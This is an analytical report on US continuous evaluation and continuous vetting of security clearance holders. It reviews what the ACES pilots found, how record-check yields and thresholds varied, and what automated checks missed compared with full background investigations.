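# Continuous evaluation of security clearance holders: what the pilots found and what it says about espionage and leaking

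## How cleared staff are checked between reinvestigations

Continuous evaluation means running automated record checks on people who already hold a US security clearance, between their scheduled background investigations. The checks look for arrests, debts and similar events in records outside the holder's workplace. The Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) tested them in a series of pilots from the late 1990s on. A successor programme, continuous vetting, has since extended them to almost everyone with a clearance and largely ended the scheduled investigations.

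A security clearance is an official finding that a person may have access to classified information. Its level depends on the harm to national security that the government expects from a disclosure: "damage" for confidential information, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the process. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86, and an investigator checks the answers against records and interviews. An adjudicator then weighs the findings under 13 guidelines, which list both conduct that raises doubt and circumstances that can allay it. About 4.2 million government and contractor staff were eligible for a clearance in October 2015.

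Because people can change after they are cleared, the traditional safeguard was a periodic reinvestigation, every 10 years for secret clearances and every 5 for top secret. Officials typically collected nothing about the person in between, according to Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler (2013) in *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security*. (Their history comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, PERSEREC, which built ACES, and it argues for wider use of the system.) The gap could be longer than scheduled because reinvestigations were often slow. The government aimed to finish most of them within 195 days, but only 22 percent of the agencies that GAO reviewed met that goal in at least three of the four quarters of fiscal 2016. By June 2017, the main investigating bureau had a backlog of about 183,000 reinvestigations.

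Clearance holders must also report certain events themselves, such as an arrest or foreign travel, and colleagues and supervisors can report what they notice. These reports cover part of the gap between reinvestigations, but somebody who expects to lose a clearance over a debt has an obvious reason to keep quiet about it. A fixed schedule may not catch such a person either, because they can see the next check coming. John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 80s, was frightened by an approaching reinvestigation and left the Navy, then went on spying through friends and relatives who still had access.

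### What outside records can show

An automated check can only find what somebody has already entered in a database, so it can cover only some of the 13 guidelines. The table lists the guidelines in the 2005 version that ACES used. The right-hand column is an inference from the kinds of data that Herbig and colleagues describe.

| Guideline | What outside records can show |
|---|---|
| Financial considerations | Much: credit reports, tax liens, overdue child support, large cash transactions |
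| Criminal conduct | Much: arrests and court records |
| Personal conduct | Some: mismatches with the questionnaire, such as an unreported job |
| Alcohol consumption; drug involvement; sexual behavior | Mainly what has led to an arrest or, for drugs, a failed test |
| Foreign influence; foreign preference | A little: travel, immigration and naturalisation records |
| Outside activities | A little: employment records |
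| Allegiance to the United States; emotional, mental, and personality disorders | Very little, short of an arrest |
| Handling protected information; use of information technology systems | Very little: the traces are on the employer's own systems |

The bottom row matters most for leaking. A person who copies classified files breaks the rules on handling protected information, but no credit bureau or county court will have a record of it. Espionage for money may leave a trail of payments, which is why PERSEREC's early work concentrated on finances.

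### From enrolment to a decision

The basic process for getting from a record to a clearance decision has changed little since the pilots, but the computer systems have changed. ACES was the research system in use up to 2013. Its operational successor is Mirador, which the Defense Department was using by 2017 while still developing it.

Enrolment starts with the questionnaire, which supplies the personal details for the searches and comes with signed releases. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs continuous vetting for most of the government. Under its guidance for contractors in *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), a person with no questionnaire date on file must complete a new questionnaire before enrolling.

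The system then has to match the person to the right records. One early pilot used Social Security numbers. Names and addresses are weaker evidence because two people can share them, and the Defense Department listed "identity resolution" among the lessons of its later pilot. Fingerprints are stronger evidence. The FBI's Rap Back service continuously monitors criminal records for people whose prints it holds. DCSA is extending the service to contractors in phases, beginning with those whose prints have been on file since May 2018, according to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where agencies and cleared companies discuss industrial security.

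ACES could then query more than 40 government and commercial databases, including the three national credit bureaus, the FBI's crime index, a network linking state criminal records, and the Treasury's file of cash transactions above $10,000. The first version could start about 5,000 checks a week, but a batch took over three weeks to complete, partly because some data holders received their requests on compact discs by courier. Mirador had seven sources working in February 2017 and another nine in testing or otherwise in progress. It queried them daily, monthly, quarterly or annually depending on the source, so some of its checks were not truly continuous.

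Business rules, which are if-then tests, determine which of the returned records anyone sees. One ACES rule, roughly, flagged a case if an agency outside the Defense Department had ended the person's clearance or access for cause and the person had left this off the last security questionnaire. The published version of the rule omits its thresholds and sources. A financial rule might flag anyone whose overdue debt exceeds a set total. The choice of threshold has a large effect on how many people are flagged. After adjudicators in the 2002 pilot complained of too many trivial cases, PERSEREC revised the financial thresholds, and the share of people flagged fell from about 9 percent to about 5 percent.

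A flagged record becomes an alert. In the process that GAO describes, an analyst then checks whether the alert concerns the right person, whether the issue is new to the government and whether it matters under the guidelines. An alert that passes all three tests is called "valid", even if it concerns only an unpaid bill. A supervisor reviews the analyst's finding, and more severe alerts take priority.

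The analyst sends a report on each valid alert to the security manager at the person's workplace. If the matter needs more investigation, the results go to an adjudicator, who applies the same standards as in any other clearance case. The adjudicator may leave the clearance alone and add a note to the file, attach a condition or a warning, or revoke the clearance. This stage can take a long time. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a contractor complained that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new posts, and that DCSA admitted it had trouble reaching some of the people whose records set off alerts.

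Clearance holders flagged by continuous evaluation get the same due process before losing a clearance as they would after a reinvestigation. For contractors, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a legal body independent of the investigators, protects that process. Its director told NISPPAC that over the previous calendar year the office had reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons, which set out the government's case against a clearance, and had rejected 90 of them as factually or legally wrong. Investigators and adjudicators had already done their work on these cases, yet about one in eleven statements was still faulty, which is a good reason not to treat a database hit as established fact.

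### Other kinds of monitoring

Continuous evaluation is easy to confuse with other ways of watching staff, such as user activity monitoring, which records and analyses what people do on an organisation's own computers, including what they open, copy, print or send. Continuous evaluation may pick up an arrest for drunk driving, but it will not pick up a bulk download of classified files, which user activity monitoring might well detect.

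An insider-threat programme is broader than either, covering an organisation's whole effort to notice and deal with staff who may harm it. It can combine computer logs, personnel files, reports from colleagues and vetting alerts. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025) describes DCSA vetting as a complement to the insider-threat work of the agency that grants the clearance. Information does not always pass between the two. Federal News Network has reported that companies worry agencies are withholding continuous-evaluation information that the companies' own insider-threat staff could use. By March 2026, a federal policy on sharing such information with contractors had been in preparation for more than three years and was still unsigned.

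A government-wide directive also allows agencies to check clearance holders' publicly available social media posts. Most agencies have held back, partly because they lack the people and expertise to collect and review the material, according to *security clearance reform* on the trade blog ClearanceJobs Blog. The pilots therefore provide almost no evidence about whether reading what clearance holders write online is useful.

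### From pilot to replacement

PERSEREC began in 1989 with the aim of making credit reports easier for investigators to use. The 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow for cash, made financial checks more urgent, and Executive Order 12968 of 1995 introduced financial disclosure for staff with especially sensitive access. A first test on real background investigations began in October 1998, and ACES pilots on current clearance holders followed from 2002. In 2008 Executive Order 13467 amended the 1995 order to provide for continuous evaluation and set up a council to lead vetting reform, but the government missed its 2010 target for implementing the checks. In September 2013 a contractor with a secret clearance shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. The reviews that followed called for faster progress, and in October 2014 the Defense Department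 began a pilot with about 100,000 people, which grew to 500,000 by December 2016. At that stage the checks were meant to supplement reinvestigations. An earlier plan to replace reinvestigations had lapsed, but Trusted Workforce 2.0, the reform that the council launched in 2018, revived it.

Continuous vetting, the product of that reform, is broader than continuous evaluation. It combines the automated checks with an agency's own data and certain investigative steps tied to a date or an event, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). DCSA reported that about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors were under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025. In September 2026 it counted about 948,000 contractor staff, roughly a quarter of the total, which is broadly consistent with the 2025 figure. Not all of these people hold clearances, because the programme also covers "public trust" posts,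 where misconduct could damage confidence in the government without affecting national security.

The Performance Accountability Council reported that enrolment of the national security workforce was complete by early 2025. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts enrolment in spring 2026 at 78 percent of everyone the government vets, but only 54 percent of public trust staff. Enrolment may also overstate coverage, since DCSA's director confirmed to GAO that some enrolled public trust staff were not yet under continuous vetting. Official figures in this field call for caution more generally, because GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 191 of the 305 statistics it tested were inaccurate or incomplete. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy, had used those statistics to oversee the system in 2024.

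The number of reinvestigations scheduled fell from 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026, and DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The Department of Energy now opens one only after an alert or other questionable information. Contractors with national security posts must still submit questionnaires on a fixed schedule, now every five years at every level, which is twice as often as before for people with a secret clearance.

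Some of the investigators' work has moved to following up continuous vetting alerts. The number of these investigations open at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). More now depends on the automated checks than in the pilot years, when a problem that the databases missed might still come out at the next full reinvestigation.

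### The argument for the checks

Officials have given several reasons for continuous evaluation, including lower costs and fairer treatment of staff. The case for it as a protection against espionage and leaking needs four premises:

1. The checks reveal relevant information that the government did not already have.
2. They reveal it sooner than the next reinvestigation would have done.
3. That information marks out people who are more likely to spy or leak.
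4. Acting on it prevents harm that would otherwise have happened.

The pilots tested whether the information was new and how early it came. Researchers can measure both fairly directly by comparing an alert with what was already in a person's file and with the date of the next investigation. The published results did not count spies or leakers, so other evidence is needed to judge whether a tax lien or an assault charge is a sign that someone is more willing to betray secrets. That evidence comes chiefly from the histories of people who did betray them. The answer also depends on how common each behaviour is, since debts are common and espionage is very rare.

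PERSEREC offered a further reason in 1999 that partly avoids this difficulty. It argued that clearance holders may be less inclined to misbehave if they cannot predict when somebody will look at their records. That could be true even if no alert ever led to a spy, but a count of alerts cannot show it, because misconduct that was deterred leaves no record.

It is hard to tell how much harm continuous evaluation prevents. Revoking a clearance cuts off future access, which helps if the person was about to abuse it. But the person still knows what they learned and can get more secrets through friends who have access, as Walker did. A milder response, such as a warning or help with a debt, might avert more harm in some cases. Finding out would require following people after an alert and comparing them with similar people who were not flagged.

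## How often the early pilots found unreported problems

The argument for continuous evaluation starts from the claim that automated checks reveal relevant facts the government does not already have. PERSEREC tested this claim in a series of pilots between 1998 and 2013. The usual measure was yield, the share of people for whom the checks found relevant information. Published yields for people who already held clearances range from 3 percent to about 22 percent, and much of that variation comes from counting different things.

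A pilot's yield might be the number of people who have a record, whose record crosses a threshold, who have an unreported problem, or who have a problem that matters to a clearance decision. The same checks can give a different number for each, and the last is normally much the smallest. Suppose an army sergeant has stopped paying a credit card bill and owes $900. The credit bureau has a record of the debt, but a business rule will flag it only if $900 is above the threshold. The sergeant may have already declared the debt on the last security questionnaire. Even if nobody had reported it, an adjudicator may decide that $900 is too little to affect the clearance.

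It can also be hard to tell whether a problem is new. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Continuing Evaluation System (ACES) Pilot* (2007) describes the process used when that department borrowed the system. ACES used its copies of old security questionnaires and the Defense Department's clearance records to pick out issues that seemed new. An earlier investigation might already have found such an issue, so an adjudicator judged whether one had and, if not, whether the issue had merit.

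### Counting records

PERSEREC's first test was the database match that began in October 1998. PERSEREC chose 15 government and commercial databases that investigators did not routinely check, including immigration, court, tax and bank records. The test mostly counted how many of 18,000 people who had recently gone through Defense Department investigations appeared in each database. The sample included military, civilian and contractor staff at three levels: secret, top secret, and sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence material that needs separate approval.

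Herbig and colleagues give three results from the match:

- Financial institutions had filed suspicious activity reports on 3 of the 18,000 people. A bank files such a report when it suspects a client of money laundering or another serious financial crime.
- Another 36 people, or 0.2 percent, had left the military with an unsuitability discharge that they were not reporting.
- In three subsets of people with secret or top secret clearances, 1.5 percent were on a federal list of parents who owed at least $500 in child support and stood to lose some or all of their tax refunds.

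Of these, the suspicious activity reports are the most relevant to espionage, because they come closest to a trace of secret payments. They were also by far the rarest, at one person in 6,000.

These results can't be converted directly into a rate of unreported security problems. The child-support figure applies only to the three subsets, and its $500 threshold came from a scheme for collecting child support, not from a judgement about security. Herbig and colleagues describe only the discharges as unreported, so investigators may already have known about the child-support debts. The researchers also matched the records without revealing whose they were, so adjudicators could not assess individual cases.

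A smaller part of the pilot did use live cases. PERSEREC sent results from 11 of the databases to investigators in Northern California who were working on 500 investigations, and asked them to rate the information. The pilot lost 135 of the 500 cases. In 61 of those, the investigators did not complete the evaluation forms. In others, people moved away, left their jobs or declined an interview, and one applicant turned out to be embezzling from an employer. For every database, at least some investigators said that the information was valuable in certain cases. That was enough to justify building the system, but it gives little indication of how often the information would be valuable.

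### How thresholds change the yield

The Air Force pilot, which began in January 2002, was the first to run ACES on current clearance holders and send the results to adjudicators. It covered 14,120 people with top secret or SCI access. The early batches included some who no longer held a clearance, so PERSEREC stopped the checks and added data sources to filter out people who had left the military. In April, officials from all eight of the Defense Department's adjudication offices met the researchers to discuss the business rules, and their suggestions led to major changes. In July, the researchers ran the revised rules on a batch of 9,700 people, and ACES flagged 9.31 percent of them, or about 900.

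More than half of the adjudicators PERSEREC surveyed thought too many of these issues were minor, which led to the change in the financial thresholds in January 2003. The new rules would flag roughly 5 percent of a batch of that size, or about 485 people. Around 400 people would therefore have stopped being issue cases even though their debts hadn't changed.

The 9.31 percent yield and PERSEREC's later 5 percent came from the same kind of check at different settings, so the later figure is not a correction of the earlier one. A lower threshold catches more people but also flags more trivial cases, and the right setting depends on how much time adjudicators should spend on small debts. This was evidently hard to judge in advance, since the adjudicators' own offices had helped write the rules that produced the 9.31 percent.

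Herbig and colleagues do not give the dollar amounts before and after the change, but other figures in their history suggest that such amounts can vary widely. The child-support list started at $500, while in a later Army pilot they single out 24 people with unpaid debts of more than $25,000.

### From a flag to a decision

The next pilot, which PERSEREC called the beta test, ran from August 2004 to February 2005 and provides the best public evidence on what happened after a flag. ACES checked 12,710 people with top secret or SCI access, including at least 1,500 from each of seven adjudication offices. It drew on 28 government and commercial records. Everyone in the sample was midway through the five-year cycle, so their last investigations were about two and a half years old.

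The business rules flagged 3 percent of the people PERSEREC checked, or about 381 people. Adjudicators reported finding new information or issues of interest in 80.6 percent of the flagged cases, or about 307 people, which is 2.4 percent of everyone checked. They took some action in 23.4 percent of the flagged cases, or about 89 people, which is 0.7 percent of everyone checked.

These head counts are approximate because the 3 percent is rounded. If the true share was between 2.5 and 3.5 percent, adjudicators acted on between 74 and 104 people. Herbig and colleagues give the action rate as 23.4 percent of all flagged cases in their appendix, but as a quarter of the cases with new information in their main text, which would be about 77 people. Either way, the checks led to action on fewer than 1 in 100 of the people in the sample.

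Some of the problems the pilots found were clearly serious. One person had tax liens of more than $185,000, another had tested positive for amphetamines, and a third had been arrested for multiple felonies, including abuse and assault. Herbig and colleagues infer that the issues were serious because adjudicators acted on them. But they do not define "action" or say how many people lost their clearances, and in this system an action can be as mild as a warning.

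Adjudicators found nothing new of interest in about 74 of the flagged cases, or roughly one in five, although the rules were supposed to pick out new issues. They still said they would want similar cases in future 84.5 percent of the time. That is slightly more than the share of cases with new information, which suggests that some adjudicators found reminders of known problems useful. After the test, a focus group of users asked PERSEREC to filter out more of the minor or already known cases, and PERSEREC adjusted the financial rules again in 2005.

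It isn't clear why the beta test flagged 3 percent when the revised rules had flagged about 5 percent in the Air Force pilot. Both pilots used the same databases, but the beta test covered a wider range of organisations and only people at the midpoint of the cycle. Either difference might explain the gap. PERSEREC may also have changed the rules again between the two pilots.

### Who gets checked, and when

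The Department of Homeland Security ran the first pilot outside the Defense Department, from March 2007 to March 2008. It had planned to submit about 20,000 people for checks against roughly 38 databases. Only people whose signed release was still valid were eligible. Eight parts of the department, including the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, supplied 12,802 cases.

ACES flagged issues in 10.7 percent of the 6,407 people who were going through an initial investigation or a periodic reinvestigation, neither of which is continuous evaluation. Among the 6,395 people it checked between investigations, it flagged 4.3 percent, or about 275. That is a large gap for two groups from the same department in the same year. One likely reason is that nobody had yet screened the new applicants, and people due for reinvestigation had gone a full cycle since their last one. Herbig and colleagues do not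 split the 10.7 percent between applicants and people being reinvestigated, so we can't tell which mattered more.

The 4.3 percent is best compared with the beta test's 3 percent, since both are shares of people flagged between investigations. No breakdown has been published of how many of the 275 had a problem that was new to an adjudicator, or how many faced any action, though adjudicators completed surveys on 1,015 of the pilot's cases. Across the pilot, ACES identified 27 cases with an issue that a previous investigation had missed. That count excludes problems that arose after the last investigation, which presumably make up most new problems.

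If problems build up over time, the checks should find more of them the longer it has been since a person's last investigation. PERSEREC set out to measure this in 2012 with a random sample of contractors who held SCI access. It grouped them by time since their last investigation, from 1 year to 4.5 years, with nearly 500 people in each group. The results would help an agency decide how often to run the checks. However, Herbig and colleagues report only how the checks compared with a full investigation, not how the findings varied between the groups.

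### Where the 21.7 percent figure comes from

The Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (November 2013) reported a much higher figure. It described a recent test on 3,370 Army service members, civilian employees and contractors, in which ACES identified 731 people, or 21.7 percent, with previously unreported derogatory information. This led to 176 reinvestigations. Ninety-nine people had serious problems, such as drug abuse, domestic abuse or financial trouble. The Army revoked the clearances of 55 of them and suspended the access of the other 44.

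The trade site ClearanceJobs reported in March 2014 that the White House's interagency review of the clearance process, dated February, had cited the same 3,370 people and the same 21.7 percent. It added that 3 percent had lost their clearances or had them suspended, which matches the 99 people in the Pentagon's account. Federal News Network then wrote that "another 3 percent" had serious problems, but those people were already included in the 21.7 percent. All of these reports appear to go back to a single test, so the repetition adds no evidence. The White House review also planned the larger pilot that began in October 2014. By the end of 2016, according to GAO, the Defense Department was aiming to have a million people in it within a year.

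That test was very probably the Army pilot that PERSEREC began in June 2012, although the two official accounts differ. Herbig and colleagues describe a random sample of 4,000 cleared Army personnel. The researchers ran ACES, queried social media, and bought public records, such as bankruptcies and jail bookings, from a commercial provider. About 22 percent of the cases had security flags, and about 5 percent led to a special investigation. By 16 May 2013 there had been 35 revocations, and 18 people had received conditional access.

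The percentages match closely, since 176 reinvestigations among 3,370 people is 5.2 percent. Herbig and colleagues list only one other Army pilot from that period, a small one on using ACES in internal investigations, and say its results are too sensitive to describe. The rise from 35 revocations to 55 also makes sense, because the Pentagon's review came out six months later and cases take time to resolve.

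Other differences are harder to explain. Neither account explains the gap of 630 people between a sample of 4,000 and a tested group of 3,370. PERSEREC normally dropped people who no longer held a clearance, but in the 2012 contractor pilot it removed only 6 of 2,500 people for that reason. The Pentagon's figures also don't include the 18 people with conditional access. They may have been outside the group of 99, or the Army may have changed its decision on some of them.

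The two accounts also describe the 22 percent differently. Herbig and colleagues call them cases with "security flags", while the Pentagon's review calls them people with previously unreported derogatory information, which is a stronger claim. It would be justified if someone had confirmed that each flag concerned the right person and was new to the government, but neither account mentions such a check. In the beta test, about a fifth of flags contained nothing new of interest to the adjudicator. As an illustration, if the same were true of the Army's flags, the yield of new problems would have been about 17 percent instead of 21.7.

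### What "unreported" does and does not imply

Some of the clearance holders in the 21.7 percent were no doubt hiding something, but a problem can also go unreported because the person did not realise it had to be reported, or because a supervisor knew about it and did not pass it on. According to ClearanceJobs, the White House review acknowledged that cleared staff received little guidance on what to report.

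Aaron Alexis, the Navy Yard gunman, is an example of someone whose supervisors did not report what they knew. During his active service the Navy knew of two arrests and had disciplined him for misconduct, but his command entered none of this in the clearance database. His regular duties did not involve classified information, so his superiors did not think of his behavior as a security matter. "We like to give people the benefit of the doubt," a Navy official told the reviewers. An automated check that found those arrests would have counted as finding unreported information, even though part of the Navy already had it.

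Other evidence also suggests that ordinary reporting misses many problems. The Department of Defense said its main adjudication office received about 45,000 incident reports a year, most of them based on clearance holders' own disclosures. With about 4.6 million people eligible for access, that is roughly one report a year for every hundred people. Bill Henderson, a former background investigator, told Federal News Network that a million top secret clearance holders produced about 8,000 reports a year, a similar rate, which he took as a sign that they under-report.

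The one-in-a-hundred figure covers reports made in a year, whereas the Army's one in five could include anything that had accumulated since each person's last investigation. The Army pilot's rules may also have flagged debts too small for anyone to feel obliged to report. The comparison supports the view that self-reporting is incomplete, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to concealment.

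### Why 3 percent and 22 percent are not rival estimates

The two figures can differ without either pilot being wrong, and the truth need not lie between them. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. If both groups were simple random samples, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points for the beta test and 1.4 for the Army pilot. The table compares the two pilots, using the Pentagon's figures for the Army.

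| | Beta test, 2004–05 | Army pilot, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 12,710 | 3,370 |
| Flagged | about 381 (3%) | 731 (21.7%) |
| New information or issues of interest to an adjudicator | about 307 (2.4%) | no separate figure |
| Sent for reinvestigation | no figure | 176 (5.2%) |
| Action on the clearance | about 89 (0.7%), any form of action | 99 (2.9%), revocation or suspension |

The difference is probably partly due to what counted as a flag. Before the beta test, PERSEREC had raised its threshold for flagging people so that adjudicators would not have to review trivial cases. The Army pilot seems to have used a lower threshold, because only about a quarter of the people it flagged went on to a reinvestigation. The 5.2 percent who were reinvestigated may be a fairer comparison with the beta test's 3 percent than the 21.7 percent who were flagged, though the steps are not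 equivalent.

The pilots also covered different groups of people. Everyone in the beta test had top secret or SCI access and had gone about two and a half years since the last investigation. The Army drew its sample from its whole cleared population, which would normally include many people with secret clearances. In 2013, about two-thirds of the people across the Defense Department with current access to classified information had it at the secret level. Reinvestigations at that level were twice as far apart as at top secret, so problems had more time to build up undetected.

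The Army pilot also used more sources. By then ACES could query more than 40 databases, compared with 28 records in the beta test, and the researchers added the commercial provider's data. The 2008 financial crisis also came between the two pilots and may have left more people with bad debts. Nobody has published an analysis that separates these effects.

Even so, the Army took action against about four times the share of people that the beta test did, compared with about seven times for flags. If anything, the fourfold figure understates the difference, because the Army's count includes only revocations and suspensions while the beta test's includes action of any kind. But PERSEREC's earlier figures for the Army, with 53 revocations and conditional clearances among 4,000 people, would make the ratio only about two to one. The Army pilot probably did find serious problems at a higher rate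 than the beta test, but not at seven times the rate.

Neither number works as a forecast for an organisation planning its own checks. A yield near 3 percent is plausible for closely vetted staff a few years after their last investigation, under rules designed to ignore small problems. A broader workforce, longer gaps between investigations or lower thresholds could push it much higher. But each time PERSEREC ran the checks on cleared people, it found some with problems that their adjudicators wanted to know about and didn't.

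### What remains unpublished

Almost all of these results are public only in summary form. PERSEREC marked its full reports on the database match, the Air Force pilot, the beta test, the Homeland Security pilot, and the 2012 contractor and Army pilots "for official use only", which restricts the circulation of unclassified documents. The main public account is the history by Herbig and colleagues, which comes from the system's own developer. One of the history's three authors, Callie Chandler, also co-wrote the full reports on most of the pilots.

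The numbers may still be right. The history includes several results that a promoter might have left out, such as the adjudicators' complaints about minor issues and the cases that ACES missed. But its authors chose which findings to call "key", and they are confident that the system would save a great deal of money. Outside researchers have had little chance to check. Six years later, *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats* (Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Defense Department by the research organisation RAND, still called the effectiveness of such programmes "somewhat obscure", because agencies had not published most of their results.

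The missing thresholds are probably the most serious gap. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a pilot found few problems because the staff were trustworthy or because the thresholds were lenient.

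## What automated checks missed compared with a full investigation

PERSEREC also compared its automated checks with full background investigations of the same people. A miss is a problem that the full investigation found and the automated check did not. A full investigation for top secret access draws on the security questionnaire, an interview with the person, records, and interviews with colleagues, references, neighbours and sometimes a former spouse.

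Comparing automated checks with a full investigation can't reveal problems that both overlook. A clearance holder who was secretly passing documents to a foreign government, and whom neither method caught, would count as a clean case on which the two agreed.

Investigators also disagree about what counts as a problem. In *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS*, Kramer, Crawford and Richmond (2005) asked two evaluators with long careers in counterintelligence to review 214 top secret reinvestigations (SSBI-PRs) that the Defense Security Service (DSS) had extended because it thought something of concern had come up. The evaluators saw nothing of concern in 42 of them. In one, the supposed issue was a mother and brother in Barbados. In any comparison, some of the misses are probably issues that a different investigator would not have recorded.

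### What ACES missed on its own

In the earliest comparison, published in 2001, PERSEREC's H. W. Timm took 11,065 reinvestigations that the Office of Personnel Management had already closed and compared the investigators' reports with the results of ACES checks on the same people. If ACES caught nearly all the serious cases, the Defense Department could drop the five-year reinvestigation of top secret clearance holders, run cheap checks on everyone at irregular intervals, and spend some of the savings on full investigations of the people they flagged.

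According to Herbig and colleagues, Timm concluded that ACES could greatly reduce the number of reinvestigations needing extra work, with "practically no decrease" in the number of serious cases identified. Their summary doesn't define "serious" or give the number of serious cases that ACES missed, so it is hard to judge how well supported the conclusion is.

The Homeland Security pilot of 2007–08 produced counts of missed cases. It also came closest to testing records alone, because ACES did not have the security questionnaires. Among people going through an initial investigation or a reinvestigation, ACES missed at least one issue in 108 cases. In 78 of those, it flagged something else about the same person, so the case would have come to an adjudicator's attention anyway, but it flagged nothing about the other 30 people, who would have appeared to have no issues.

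In those 30 cases, ACES missed 16 issues that had come up only in the interview and nine that were on the questionnaire. It also missed nine that it could have flagged under a different business rule. (These add up to 34, presumably because some people had more than one issue.) None of the 30 people was refused eligibility or lost it. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if nearly one in ten such people deserved to lose a clearance, a group of 30 could include none of them.

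ACES missed something in 108 cases, or at least 10.6 percent of those that anyone assessed. The count came from the adjudicators' surveys, which covered only 1,015 cases in the whole pilot. Dividing it by the 6,407 people ACES checked in this part of the pilot would give 1.7 percent. The 10.6 percent figure is the better guide, though Herbig and colleagues do not explain how the department chose the 1,015 cases.

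### When the automated option included more than records

In later comparisons, the automated option performed as well as the full investigation or slightly better. In spring 2008, PERSEREC used Army cases to compare three automated strategies with the traditional top secret investigation. Each of the four methods found 83 to 89 percent of the issues and 96 to 98 percent of the issue cases.

The second range is higher because finding one issue is enough to catch a case. If someone has unpaid debts, a drunk-driving arrest and an undeclared foreign fiancé, a check that finds only the debts catches the case but misses two of the three issues. The traditional investigation fell within the same ranges, so it also missed at least 11 percent of the known issues.

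A Navy pilot in 2010–11 covered 3,250 investigations of two kinds used for secret clearances. For one kind, the automated option would have found 99.7 percent of the adverse issues, compared with 99.2 percent for the traditional method. For the other, the automated option would have found 99.6 percent and the traditional method 98.7 percent. The automated options missed issues in eight cases, none of which ended in an adverse decision. These are the best results in the series but also the least surprising. An investigation at the secret level already consists largely of record checks, so the pilot mostly compared one set of databases with another.

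The 2012 study of 2,494 contractors was a harder test for automated checks because the full investigation for SCI access includes many interviews. The automated option identified issues at a rate of 78 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for the full investigation. The rates for two alternatives built on commercial data providers were 75.2 and 69.4 percent. These seem to be shares of all the issues that any method found. If so, even the full investigation missed more than a fifth of them.

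The totals were similar, but each method caught people whom the other missed. The automated option found 35 issue cases that the full investigation missed, and it missed 23 that the full investigation found. This is only weak evidence that the automated option is better, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time by chance. Herbig and colleagues do not give the total number of issue cases, so the 23 cannot be converted into a miss rate.

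All of this is weaker evidence about databases than it looks, because the automated options included material that no database had supplied.

| Comparison | What the automated option had besides database results |
|---|---|
| Closed reinvestigations, 2001 | Not stated |
| Homeland Security, 2007–08 | No questionnaire or interview |
| Army, 2008 | Questionnaire admissions and other standard parts of the full investigation |
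| Navy, 2010–11 | Not spelled out, but the questionnaire was the most productive source |
| Contractors, 2012 | Questionnaire, interview and local agency checks |

An older study, *SSBI Source Yield* (Carney, 1996), examined 1,028 first-time investigations at four agencies, all of people aged 28 or over with at least one issue in their background. The questionnaire revealed the issue in 60 percent of cases, and the interview raised that to 81 percent. An automated option credited with both would therefore identify about four-fifths of the cases before anyone queried a database. The proportion may differ in a reinvestigation, which covers fewer years, but the questionnaire and interview probably account for most of the 78 percent in the contractor study.

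Because both sides of the comparison used the same questionnaire and interview, they also necessarily agreed on whatever the person admitted. The databases and the other human sources could differ only on what the person had not admitted, so the 58 disputed cases in the contractor study must have involved such information.

In Carney's data, records were reasonably good at revealing issues that people had not disclosed. When investigators consulted financial records, they found such an issue about 7 percent of the time, a higher rate than for any other source they used in most cases. The rate was 5.6 percent for workplace interviews, 3.3 percent for police and court records, and 1.2 percent for the FBI's name check. Interviews with former spouses had the highest rate, 12.3 percent, but investigators interviewed only 163 former spouses.

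None of the comparisons with a questionnaire and interview shows what database checks can find between investigations. Two years after being cleared, a person has normally not completed a new questionnaire or interview, and continuous evaluation in its original form used neither.

### Problems that seldom leave a record

Foreign ties are probably the largest category that record checks tend to miss. Foreign influence was the first issue listed in 15 percent of Carney's cases, second only to money problems at 28 percent. Criminal conduct accounted for just 7 percent. Finances and crime, the two areas that outside records cover best, thus made up about a third of the total. (The reviewers did not list issues in order of importance, so this is only a rough guide.)

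Continuous evaluation checks can pick up some of these ties, since a Department of Defense notice lists records of foreign travel and foreign contacts among their results. But travel records reveal little about whom the traveller met, and records of foreign contacts presumably depend largely on what people choose to report. In one case that Kramer and colleagues describe, references told investigators about a man's marriage to a British citizen, and his former wife described his continuing contact with a nanny in Latvia, neither of which a credit bureau would have had reason to know about.

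In interviews, several people in the same study disclosed counselling or medication for anxiety or depression, and a reference had heard that another man had attended an alcohol programme in Japan. Luckey and colleagues recommended in 2019 that the government establish authority to obtain mental health information, local criminal records and data on significant financial activity from outside the federal system. This data would narrow the gap between automated checks and full investigations, but collecting it would reduce privacy and might make people less willing to seek help.

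Usually only the employer has evidence that someone mishandled documents. In one of the reinvestigations, a supervisor described an accidental security violation. Such violations were the first issue in just 2 percent of Carney's cases, but that figure probably understates how common they are among current clearance holders, since many first-time applicants have had little opportunity to mishandle secrets.

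Grievances do not feature in the comparisons. None of the 13 guidelines lists resentment of an employer as an issue, so an investigator who heard about it might not record it, and the comparison could not then count it as something ACES missed. But resentment may matter a good deal for sabotage or leaking. PERSEREC's *Selected Reports* summarises a small set of attacks by IT staff in which managers had only a limited time to intervene once an employee's disgruntlement surfaced. Colleagues and supervisors are best placed to notice it.

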